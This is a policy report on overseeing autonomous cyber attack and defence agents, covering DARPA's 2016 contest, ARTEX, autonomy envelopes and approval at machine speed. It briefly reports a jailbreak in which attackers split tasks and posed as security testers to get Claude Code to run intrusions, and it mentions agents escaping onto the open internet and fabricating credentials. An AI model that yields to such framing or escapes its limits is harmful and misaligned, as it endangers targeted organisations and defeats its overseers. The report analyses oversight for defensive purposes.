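# Overseeing contests between autonomous offensive and defensive AI systems

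## What is a contest between autonomous attack and defence systems, and how far has it come?

In a contest between autonomous cyber systems, some software attacks computer networks and other software defends them. People set the goals but do not choose each move. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the first public contest of this kind, the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams entered, and seven machines reached the final to compete for prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

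Ten years after the 2016 final, software that attacks or defends with little human direction operates on the networks of banks, hospitals, power companies and governments. Criminals and spies use it without anyone's permission. Defenders are more cautious, because a defence that acts on its own can shut down the system it protects. Unlike the final, these networks have no referee, so someone else has to set limits on the software, stop it when it goes wrong and take responsibility for the damage. It is still largely unclear which institutions can do that.

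### Attack, defence and what an agent adds

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides a cyber attack into seven stages. The attacker learns what systems the target has, scans them for openings, finds a vulnerability (a mistake in software or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended) and exploits it to get in. This often gives access only to a minor account, so the attacker tries to gain administrator rights and reach other machines, sets up a way to keep that access, and copies data out.

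Defenders try to interrupt an attack as early as they can. They patch, which means replacing flawed software with a corrected version. They also watch for intruders, sort real alarms from false ones, and take containment actions, such as isolating a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a login. Patching and containment can both harm the owner even when the diagnosis is right, because a patched program may stop working with other programs and users can't reach an isolated server.

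Scripts have automated single steps of attack and defence for decades. An agent also chooses the next step. It consists of an AI model, now usually a large language model, inside a program that gives it tools and memory. The model picks an action, the program runs it, and the model uses the result to pick the next one. An autonomous cyber agent carries out several steps of attack or defence without a human approving each one. An offensive agent tries to enter, control or damage systems for a criminal, a state or an authorised test. A defensive agent finds weaknesses, repairs them or contains intruders for a network's owner. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and grants its permissions, and the developer is the company that trained the underlying model.

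"Human oversight" of such an agent can mean two things. A person may approve each action before the agent takes it, or may supervise, watching the agent act and stepping in when needed. Supervision is faster than approval, but it gives the person control only if there is enough time to step in between an action and its effects. Approval can also turn into supervision in practice, because someone who approves hundreds of requests a day has probably stopped reading them.

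### A contest with a referee

The organisers of the 2016 final gave each machine programs that no one had analysed before, with flaws built into them. The machine had to find the flaws, write repaired replacements, and write a "proof of vulnerability", a working attack that either crashed a rival's copy in a controlled way or read a secret from its memory. Play lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to the start and end times in Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Brumley (2018) described an air gap that cut the machines off from outside networks, so no one could help or interfere.

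Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, set out the scoring that they had designed. In every round, each program that a machine defended earned it

score = availability × security × evaluation

The score was the product of availability, security and evaluation. Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if the repaired program failed tests of its normal functions or needed over 5 percent more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke the program in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six rivals that the machine broke. A machine that did everything right scored 4, and a machine that did nothing scored 2, or 1 if a rival attacked it successfully. A program that no longer worked scored zero, however secure it was. Installing a patch also reduced that program's availability to zero for a full round, and rivals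 could download the patch and search it for holes.

These rules penalised eager defence. Competitors proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable, so machines that patched in advance often lost points for unnecessary downtime. Mayhem, the winner, ranked first on availability but only sixth of seven on both security and attack, according to slides from the summer school ISSISP (2017). In *the only winning move*, the security analyst fuzzyll (2016) calculated from DARPA's published data that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and come third, behind Mayhem with 270,042 and Xandra with 262,036.

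That figure may overstate how well the idle machine would have done. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched, and could have worked against an unpatched machine. fuzzyll raised this possibility but did not test it. The idle machine's score also reflects how few attacks succeeded in 2016. Price and colleagues point out that patching early becomes the better strategy when most programs will be compromised anyway. How quickly a defender should patch depends on how good the attackers are, and attackers have improved a great deal since 2016.

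Some teams went beyond breaking their rivals' programs and patching their own. One team's attacks trapped the victim's processor in an endless loop after scoring. This could slow unrelated programs on the same host and made the cause hard to trace. Several teams hid back doors in their own patches to exploit any rival that copied them. The organisers had expected this, and no rival used a patch that contained a back door.

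DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016) records the referees' role. Around round 67, Mayhem's team complained that its machine seemed to have stopped attacking. The referees found that it was submitting attacks on programs that were no longer in the game. They paused play for about 20 minutes, tested their own equipment and found no fault in it. The programme manager, Mike Walker, then said he would allow a reboot only if all the teams agreed. The teams voted against it, but Mayhem still won because of its early lead.

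A separate verification team replayed the results. When its results for third and fourth place differed from the referees', the verifiers traced the discrepancy to a bug in their own system, and the organisers delayed the third prize until they had checked again. The referees signed the game archive with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters the file. DARPA (2016) released all the code the machines had written so that outsiders could study it. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called the event a "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed.

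DARPA could do all this because it controlled the room, the programs and the prize money. On a real network, the attacker has not agreed to any rules, and nobody can pause it to investigate a fault. Each owner keeps its own logs, and outsiders seldom see the attacker's records. A company's systems also connect to those of its suppliers and customers, so a defender may isolate a machine that somebody else needs. The company is harmed by its own outages, but no formula penalises it for those it causes elsewhere.

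### The attacking side

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a hacking group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) relays the company's account. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing routine security testing. Claude scanned networks, wrote exploit code, collected credentials and organised the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in only a few times per intrusion. The campaign succeeded against a small number of targets. Claude sometimes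 fabricated passwords.

The percentage is Anthropic's estimate about its own product, and it measures the amount of work done. The few human interventions may well have covered the most important decisions. Even so, the campaign targeted 30 organisations with only occasional human involvement, rather than a team of specialists for each.

Controlled tests give a cleaner measure of what a model can do alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a cyber range, a practice network where an agent must complete a 32-step intrusion. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it from start to finish. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to make the model generally available because it could find and exploit unknown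 flaws on its own.

Mythos Preview struggled, though, against a hardened network with active defenders. This is the most useful part of the result for defence, since many range tests have no active defenders. It may not hold for long, because Anthropic has since produced a successor, Mythos 5. Shahriar and colleagues summarise a study in which another offensive system, ARTEMIS, outperformed 9 of 10 human professionals on a live network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS cost roughly $18 an hour, compared with $60 for the professionals.

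By late 2026, criminals were commonly using tools of this sort. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source framework that turns plain-language goals into commands for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) lists attacks since August on finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. At South Korean financial institutions, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people.

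The size of another case is less certain. Attackers broke into a cloud backup service of the software supplier ConnectWise and then targeted its customers. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that this enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments. But *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (Anews, 2026) quotes an FBI statement that mentions only "attempted authentication" against that number. The weaker claim is safer because it is in the FBI's own words.

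ARTEX also shows that a single party can do little to withdraw such a tool. It contains no AI model and connects to whichever one the user prefers. According to the FBI, attackers mostly chose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did not visibly refuse requests framed as security testing. ARTEX's developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, took the code down on 8 October and said it was meant for authorised tests, but others had already copied it. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that in early November researchers counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. The true number of installations is probably far higher.

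### The defending side

DARPA ran a second competition for defensive systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025. Its entrants used language models to find and patch flaws in open-source software. Unlike the machines of 2016, they did not attack one another, so the competition tested repair but not containment.

Shahriar and colleagues offer the best available data on how much freedom designers give agents in general. They reviewed 274 papers, including 2026 work added in later revisions, and placed each purely offensive or purely defensive system on a four-level scale.

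| Level of autonomy | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: recommends only | 0 | 5 |
| 1: assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2: acts alone, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3: acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |
| Total | 47 | 35 |

Of the offensive systems, 83 percent ran essentially without human approval, compared with 14 percent of the defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference to a deliberate choice by defenders, who have to explain their actions and keep services running. A mistaken quarantine can cut off a working business. That risk is greatest when systems respond to intruders, but only 6 papers covered response, while 27 covered detection.

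The count covers research systems, and its levels describe the authority that designers gave them, which may differ from what the systems could do. Offensive prototypes often run inside sandboxes, test environments cut off from real systems, where mistakes do no harm, so their designers probably saw little need for an approval step. The comparison also leaves out systems that can serve both sides. But the gap is wide enough that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it, and ARTEX suggests that real attackers grant their agents similar freedom.

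Recent events have also shown that defenders who find flaws quickly can still struggle to fix them. In November 2026 two US senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the White House task force on AI. They complained that testing and installing fixes across connected systems "can take weeks or months" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). The same week, Clayton blamed a spate of outages at banks, technology companies and airlines on the rush to patch flaws that defenders' AI scanners had found. He said systems went down for an upgrade and did not all come back as expected.

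Clayton gave his explanation in a television interview, and it is no substitute for an investigation. If he is right, AI had sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the safe installation of patches, and those companies had a problem similar to the one in the 2016 contest, where each patch made a service unavailable for a round. The senators asked Clayton for a new "national cyber defense grand challenge" to show how far AI can cut the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting against it. A competition that rewarded only speed would leave out the part of the 2016 score on which Mayhem did best.

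### The governance latency gap

If offensive agents act freely and defensive agents wait for permission, the defenders may lose because approval comes too late. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, call this problem the "governance latency gap". It arises when operating a system safely requires action faster than human judgement, authorisation or accountability procedures allow. In their example, attackers have compromised a substation in an electricity grid. The grid may need to isolate the substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, but the regulatory procedures take minutes or longer.

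Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that this shifts authority to an earlier point, to the people who designed the defensive agent, chose its thresholds and wrote the limits on what it may do. Nobody approves the isolation when it happens. When a regulator later asks who cut off the substation, the answer may be a chain of designers, vendors and owners rather than an operator. They describe fully agentic defence as still "largely conceptual or early stage", and most operators of critical infrastructure keep their systems under fixed rules and human oversight.

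The substation example does not show that a fast response requires an agent, because a fixed rule can also act in milliseconds. Yazdinejad and colleagues exclude rule-based isolation from their definition of agentic defence, and note that current practice forbids such systems to operate physical switches without human authorisation. The gap becomes a problem for agents when a response must be fast and must also depend on circumstances that nobody could write into a rule beforehand.

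ARTEX points to a slower version of the gap. An analyst on duty can approve many containment actions in three hours, but that is little time for a supplier, its customers and the police to agree on which of them should act. Infosecurity Magazine notes that ARTEX makes enough noise to trigger alerts, yet moves too fast for defenders to coordinate a response. In the ARTEX cases, at least, the harmful delay seems to arise between organisations as much as between one analyst and one agent.

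Many security practitioners think talk of unmanageable machines is overblown. Johnson (2026) collected their views in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* in September, after agents from several developers had hacked their way onto the open internet. The best-known case was the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but complained that people were using them as an excuse for arguments about doom. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, observed that the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, so a model could not copy itself to ordinary computers and run there. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dismissed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the entire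 internet within 6 to 12 months. He said nobody had explained how such a swarm would persist or evade law enforcement.

They argue that the necessary tools already exist. Matt Hartman, a former official of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, named monitoring what agents do, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. The FBI's alert partly supports him. ARTEX does best against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, and the bureau recommended the familiar measures of listing everything that faces the internet, restricting administrative access and giving each application only the permissions it needs. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) similarly argues that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses for AI to find. It also warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so the threat may be near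 even though the remedies are familiar.

This is a persuasive answer to predictions of an internet takeover, but it is less useful for deciding who should have authority. Although Hartman accepts that controls "will inevitably involve trade-offs in capability and speed", a list of controls doesn't determine who makes those trade-offs for a hospital, or who checks them when the hospital's network depends on a supplier's. Practitioners who spoke to Johnson also criticised the absence of federal oversight and of truly independent review. Their examples are mostly of agents that escape or misbehave, but a defensive agent can also do harm within its permissions if it misreads an alarm and cuts off a supplier on which other organisations depend. Monitoring would show what the agent had done, but the owner who granted its permissions might have no authority over the organisations that lost service,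 and no duty to them.

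## Who decides what a defensive agent may do without asking a human?

A defensive agent can do only what its permissions allow, so the most important decision about its freedom comes before it meets an attacker. Someone chooses which actions it may take alone, on which machines and for how long, and when it must stop and ask. Three parties can claim a say, and they often want different things: the manager whose service would go down, the security team that has to stop the intruder, and the vendor that knows how the agent behaves.

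### Why defenders hold back

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the British agency, explains why defenders can't simply copy the way attackers use AI. He opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker has to find an exploit that works or a way to avoid detection, while a defender also has to get other people in the organisation to accept a risk.

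The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) relays the rest of the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Software can easily detect whether an attack has worked, because the exploit runs or the malware contacts its operator. Defence often gives no such signal. If nothing happens after an agent blocks some traffic, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one. The agent also works on live systems, and its mistakes can take them down. Chismon therefore wants a human to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. He added that some boards would see little difference between an outage caused by their own defenders and one caused by an intruder.

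Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks attackers are less free than this suggests. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, he says an offensive agent that scans the wrong target or contacts a victim can get its operator arrested. An engineer whose defensive agent breaks a connection faces an outage review, discipline or perhaps a lawsuit. Krell has a fair point about spies and careful gangs, but the threat of arrest seems to restrain ordinary criminals less. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the intelligence firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running ARTEX and similar frameworks, though some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

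Chismon proposes judging each defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ending one employee's session is low-risk on all five criteria, since it affects one person, who can log in again. Resetting every password in a hospital is high-risk on most of them. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a human without changing the system. Chismon suggests that organisations start with these, for example by having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. Most of the defensive research systems that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed already do more than advise.

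It is hard to prove that an action is low risk, and Chismon says this needs further research. Closing a network port, for example, is harmless only if nobody needs the port. He asks whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. AI might also take a program apart and establish which network calls it could ever make. This second test would be stronger, because logs record only past traffic and may not include a payroll job that runs once a year.

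Until someone solves this problem, the NCSC's advice is conservative. Its 24 November guidance on ARTEX-like tools said agentic defence would eventually be the best answer but would take time to mature. Several of the measures it recommended in the meantime work at machine speed without an agent's judgment. Rate limits slow an automated attacker, bot challenges block it, and decoy files raise an alarm when anyone accesses them. A defender can ask how much of the job a fixed rule would do before giving an agent more freedom.

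### The outages of November 2026

Human control alone doesn't make a defensive action safe. Jay Clayton, for example, blamed outages at banks and airlines on hurried patching. In the interview that Greig and Smalley quote, he said some systems have to hand off to others and "those handoffs are not coming back as expected". He described institutions taking down and upgrading their own systems, and did not mention agents installing anything. If he is right, people probably made most of the patching decisions and still misjudged the effects.

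Patches of this kind are hard to rank by the NCSC's criteria. Each one may change a single system and look easy to reverse, but the problems begin in that system's connection to another, which may belong to a different department or company. The patch therefore affects more than the person installing it can see. An agent authorized to install patches would face the same problem, and it could make the same mistake on many systems before anyone noticed.

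Clayton called the events "just an upgrade in patching", but his account needs some caution because he has publicly urged the use of AI to find and patch flaws and had a reason to prefer a mild explanation. Pressure to delegate more to agents is growing regardless. The two senators who wrote to him that week asked for defensive tools that continuously find weaknesses, develop and test fixes, and block attacks before they spread. They also asked for security standards for autonomous agents, which would have to specify how much of this work an agent may finish alone.

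### Writing the limits down

Calls for limits agreed in advance predate today's language-model agents. In 2023 two research centres, CSET at Georgetown University and CETaS at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examined how autonomous cyber defence could move from the laboratory to live networks. The agents of that time mostly learned by trial and error in simulated networks, where mistakes did no damage. Moving them to live networks raised the question of what they could safely act on, which more recent proposals try to answer with written rules.

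Yazdinejad and colleagues, who described the governance latency gap, propose that each operator document an "autonomy envelope". It lists the actions that an agent may take automatically, such as isolating part of a network, rerouting control traffic, slowing traffic or deploying decoys. It also lists equipment that the agent may not alter without "emergency authority", such as the relays that protect a power line, but they don't specify who holds that authority. The agent's permission to act expires unless a human renews it. If the agent's sensors fail, a constraint is violated or its confidence drops, it falls back to a safe state the operator defined beforehand.

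Within the envelope, an escalation rule tells the agent when to stop and involve a human:

escalate if t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

t is presumably the time for which the agent has been acting alone, and T is the limit on it. This limit stops a temporary measure from becoming permanent unnoticed. Confidence is how sure the agent is that it has found an attack. Risk is the damage its response could do, measured for instance by the load imbalance it might cause in an electricity grid. Externality is the effect on other organisations. If confidence falls below τ_C, or any of the other thresholds is crossed, the agent must either request authorisation or move to a safe mode with less authority.

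Because the conditions are joined by "or", meeting any one of them means the agent has to ask a human. An agent that is 99 percent sure of an attack still has to ask if its response would cut off a neighbouring operator. This protects outsiders better than a rule that combines everything into one score, where high confidence could outweigh a large effect on someone else.

Yazdinejad and colleagues also name actions that should trigger escalation:

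- affecting another organisation's systems
- involving shared operators or the links between grids
- widening a block
- approaching a safety margin
- deploying deception

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the envelope, which gives deception as an example of an action the agent may take automatically. An operator would have to decide which rule applies, perhaps by allowing decoys on its own machines and requiring approval for more ambitious deception.

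The proposal sets no numerical thresholds and leaves risk tolerance to operators and regulators. It suggests judging the result by how often the agent escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should. An attacker could exploit either error. For example, an intruder who knows that low confidence sends a case to a human can generate hundreds of ambiguous alarms and bury the real one. The agent can apply the externality condition only if it knows who depends on the machine, and the owners whose handoffs failed in November seem not to have known this about their own systems.

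### Borrowing from self-driving cars

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, define the limits more formally. They borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, the set of conditions under which a car may drive itself, such as particular roads or weather. Their version for cyber defence is

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A is the set of asset classes, T the set of time windows, D the set of data sensitivity levels and P the set of possible responses. The multiplication signs stand for every combination of the four, and the domain is the subset that the deployer has authorised. Permission therefore depends on the whole combination, so an agent may be allowed to isolate a test server during normal operation but not during a planned migration.

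Kang and colleagues fill in the four dimensions for a company's security operations centre, the team that watches for alarms and responds to them.

| Dimension | The agent may act | The agent may not act alone | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines, sandboxed accounts | Production access roles, customer-facing services | Two people must approve |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes | The agent only advises if information about planned changes is missing or out of date |
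| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets | The agent needs explicit authorisation beforehand |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke logins across the organisation, change policies that affect other customers of a shared service | The action is forbidden, and taking it costs the deployer its "safe harbour", a way of showing due care |

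Even a coarse version of this scheme has 336 combinations if it uses four classes of asset, four kinds of time window, three levels of data and the seven responses that Kang and colleagues mention. No manager will consider each one, so people approve rules that cover large blocks of them, including some combinations that nobody has thought about.

The domain can also expand during an emergency. An exception may temporarily let the agent isolate production machines that are normally off limits, if there are strong signs of ransomware and the agent has recent proof that the systems it relies on are intact. This makes the scheme more useful, because the ordinary limits are most harmful during an attack. It also gives whoever writes the exceptions as much authority as whoever writes the domain. An attacker who could fake the signs of ransomware could use an exception to make the agent shut down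 a healthy service.

Separately from the domain, the agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, s0, it proposes an action and a human decides. In s1 it acts alone, but only in ways the team can undo within a set time, such as quarantining one machine for a few minutes. In s2 it takes high-impact actions that someone authorised beforehand and that people must review afterwards. In s3 it halts and keeps only minimal authority. Alarms, human overrides and failed checks on software updates can move it between states.

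The right to act in s1 or s2 also depends on having a rehearsed way to undo every reversible action. If a rehearsal fails, or recovery takes longer than the time allowed, the agent loses its authority for that kind of action until the team has tested it again. This is one of the more practical ideas in the proposal because it ties permission to something the deployer has recently shown it can do.

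Kang and colleagues test the scheme on imagined incidents. In one, an agent sees files on a critical server being renamed in bulk, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that software uses to log in. The renaming was an approved migration, and a customer-facing service goes down. In their audit, the logs were complete, a person could have intervened in time and the rollback worked. The failure was that nobody had entered the migration into the agent's operating domain.

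In this example, Kang and colleagues treat the response as reversible, s1, although they elsewhere give freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action, s2. If the response had been labelled high-impact, the agent would have needed formal authorisation, and probably the approval of two people. Being too optimistic about what counts as reversible can therefore remove a human from the decision without anyone changing the rules. The test is a worked argument with invented incidents, so it can expose such gaps but can't show how often they would affect real agents.

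### Could a human have stepped in?

Many organisations claim to have a human in the loop, and Kang and colleagues turn the claim into a number. Their intervention probability is

P_int(s, t) = the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within the time limit τ_O, given control state s and time t

They propose estimating it from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alarms, whether the override channels worked and who was on call. Drills are a simple way to get such records. Suppose a company runs 200 drills in which an agent starts a mistaken action, and a qualified analyst stops it within the limit in 184 of them. The estimate is 184/200 = 0.92. The statistical uncertainty is fairly small, with a range of about 0.87 to 0.95.

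Averaging can cause a larger error. If half of the drills took place by day and half at night, the company might have stopped 98 of 100 by day and 86 of 100 at night. The total is still 184 of 200, but the night figure matters more against an attacker who chooses the hour. The definition includes the time t because a deployer that reports one number for the whole year hides its weakest shift. An attacker may also interfere with the override channel itself, which an ordinary drill won't capture.

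The time limit needs as much scrutiny as the probability, because a company can raise its score by giving analysts ten minutes rather than two. If isolating a server interrupts payments within seconds, an override after ten minutes restores the server but doesn't prevent the interruption. So the limit should depend on how fast an action does damage, which varies by machine.

### Whose losses count

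The limits depend on which losses a deployer chooses to count, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows. An agent suspects that an intruder controls a server. Wrongly isolating the server costs the company $50,000 in lost business, and waiting for a human during a real attack costs $400,000. For simplicity, assume that a correct decision costs nothing.

If p is the probability that the attack is real, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 50,000 and waiting has an expected cost of p × 400,000. Acting alone is cheaper when

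p > 50,000 / (50,000 + 400,000) = 0.11

So the company should let the agent act once the chance of an attack exceeds 11 percent, even though the agent would be wrong in most cases near that threshold. Suppose that suppliers and customers also use the server, and that a mistaken isolation costs them $600,000. Including their losses raises the total cost of the mistake to $650,000 and the threshold to 650,000 / 1,050,000, or 62 percent, even though the agent, the alarm and the attacker are the same.

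Counting outsiders' losses can also favour acting without waiting. If the intruder could spread to those customers and cost them another $600,000, waiting becomes more expensive and the threshold falls again.

| Losses that the deployer counts | Cost of a wrong isolation | Cost of waiting during an attack | The agent may act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | $50,000 | $400,000 | 11% |
| Also outsiders' losses from a wrong isolation | $650,000 | $400,000 | 62% |
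| Also outsiders' losses if the attack spreads | $650,000 | $1,000,000 | 39% |

The result also depends on the simplifying assumption. If isolating the server cost outsiders $600,000 even when the attack was real, and waiting did them no harm, then with these figures it would never be worth letting the agent act without asking a human. The company would do better to find a response that kept its customers connected.

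The result also depends on how quickly a human responds. Suppose an analyst who always judges correctly approves a necessary isolation in time in 92 percent of cases. The expected cost of asking during a real attack then falls from $400,000 to 8 percent of that, or $32,000. Counting only its own losses, the company should let the agent act alone when the probability of a real attack is above 61 percent, rather than 11 percent. Good staffing therefore reduces the need for autonomy, and cutting the night shift strengthens the case for giving the agent more freedom.

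These thresholds apply to the true probability of an attack, which is often much lower than an agent's confidence. If a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases, but only one case in 1,000 is an attack, about 9 percent of its alarms are real. That is below even the lowest threshold in the table. An agent that treated each alarm as 99 percent certain would repeatedly isolate healthy servers.

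Whoever sets the costs therefore holds much of the authority over the agent, even if someone else approves its permissions. A security team can insist that a human review every doubtful case, and the agent can still act at a threshold of 11 percent because another department assigned a low cost to outages. A company also has little reason to include losses that it won't have to pay. A separate externality threshold, such as the one Yazdinejad and colleagues propose, partly makes up for this, but only if someone outside the company helps set it.

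### Who signs off

Official guidance clearly requires organisations to assign these responsibilities but gives less direction on who should get them. The main document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It covers AI agents in general and recommends them for repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, a description that does not fit quarantining a disputed server during an attack.

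Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes the British summary, which advises organisations to work out before deployment who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. If an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does, the agent "is not ready for deployment". The agencies also want agents to have the least access they need, for the shortest time, with temporary credentials. These access restrictions enforce limits on an agent's actions better than instructions do, since an agent can't misuse a login it doesn't have.

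In August the NCSC added that organisations should first assess how much autonomy a system needs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it also warned them not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, which can be bypassed. The advice came in a blog post that formal guidance will eventually replace. A deployer that follows this advice can't leave its vendor to set the agent's limits, even though the vendor may know much more about how the agent behaves.

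In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the deploying organisation defines the agent's operating domain, tracks its versions and approves high-impact actions. A supervisor in the security operations centre watches the agent and can suspend it. The vendor tests whether the agent works within the declared domain, discloses its known limits and supplies safety updates. If an outside firm monitors the network, it can hold back actions awaiting approval. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the NCSC's planned system would likewise have system owners authorise the changes that agents make in real time.

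Putting the system owner first makes sense, because the owner knows best how much harm an outage would do. But the owner also needs the security team, which knows more about what an intruder could do if the agent waits, and the vendor, which has the best evidence on how often the agent's alarms are right. The security team will tend to stress the danger of an intrusion, the owner will tend to stress uptime, and the vendor has a product to sell. None of them has much reason to represent the suppliers and customers whose losses raised the threshold from 11 to 62 percent.

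Sign-off also goes out of date. A vendor's update can change how an agent interprets the same alarm, so a manager who approved an envelope in January may be responsible for quite different behaviour in June. Kang and colleagues want the record of each action to identify the versions of the model, prompt and policy behind it, which would at least show afterwards what had changed. Reopening the approval whenever an update alters the agent's decisions would be safer, but it would slow down urgent updates, which may leave a known weakness in place.

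### Does approval mean anything at machine speed?

For some actions, human approval becomes a formality because the agent has to act faster than people can think, as when it must isolate a substation within milliseconds. Calling the operator on duty a "human in the loop" would then be misleading, because the operator can at most reverse the action. Reversal may be enough for a quarantined laptop, but restoring a payment server doesn't bring back the payments that failed in the meantime.

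Many other decisions leave more time, as even the fast ARTEX intrusions did. In these cases, the greater danger is that the analyst has too many proposals to read. If an agent sends 300 requests in an eight-hour shift, the analyst has 96 seconds for each, with no breaks or other work. Kang and colleagues accept that a dashboard provides oversight only if a qualified person can understand the action and override it in time. They want the dashboard to show the affected assets, the agent's uncertainty, the likely consequences and whether the team can undo the action.

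However, they mainly measure speed and whether the override channel works. An analyst who approved everything within ten seconds would have an excellent response time. A better test would mix mistaken proposals with genuine ones, without telling the analyst which are which, and count how many of the mistaken ones the analyst rejects. If staff know that every drill calls for an override, the 0.92 in the earlier example measures their reaction speed much more than their judgement. Requiring two approvals helps only if the second person checks the proposal independently.

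Krell suggests reducing the number of approval requests. He would approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, provided each asset has a clear owner and there is a tested way to undo the change, and keep human approval for actions with broad or uncertain effects. This is probably the most realistic answer to the sceptic, since it reserves people's attention for the cases where they can make a difference. However, deciding the boundary of each class then matters more than most individual approvals, and a committee that meets twice a year to set those boundaries may never see the alarms that result from them.

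Under the time limits that Yazdinejad and colleagues propose, the agent's authority lapses unless a human renews it. This prevents a tired or absent supervisor from extending the agent's freedom by failing to respond. But it also gives an intruder a reason to wait for the limit to expire, so the rule protects a network only if someone is available to renew the agent's authority.

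## Who holds authority when the defence reaches beyond one organisation?

A company can let its agent isolate the company's own server, but it has no right to send the agent into a supplier's machine, even if the intruder is working from there. The agent's autonomy envelope therefore ends at the edge of the company's network. Attackers often work from outside that network, on computers they have already compromised, and the owners may not know. Dealing with such a machine requires either the owner's agreement or action by someone with wider authority.

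Governments are trying several arrangements for defence that reaches beyond one organisation. Britain plans to connect defensive agents that belong to many organisations. The US has a new White House task force on AI, and the FBI already obtains warrants to delete malware from private computers. Japan lets its police and military disable attacking machines, with oversight from an independent commission. In each case, it matters who authorises an action and on what evidence, whether the affected owner is told, who reviews the action, and what the owner can do about a mistake.

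### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a "national cyber shield" in April 2026. A month later Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said it should be running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. The shield would protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published its plan in July.

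The plan has "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time, working together as human red and blue teams do now. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the NCSC thinks the agents must be reliable enough to make significant changes to live systems, find and fix flaws without waiting for people, and share what they learn with other organisations' agents. At the national level, automated systems would scan important ranges of British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses and quickly block malicious domains.

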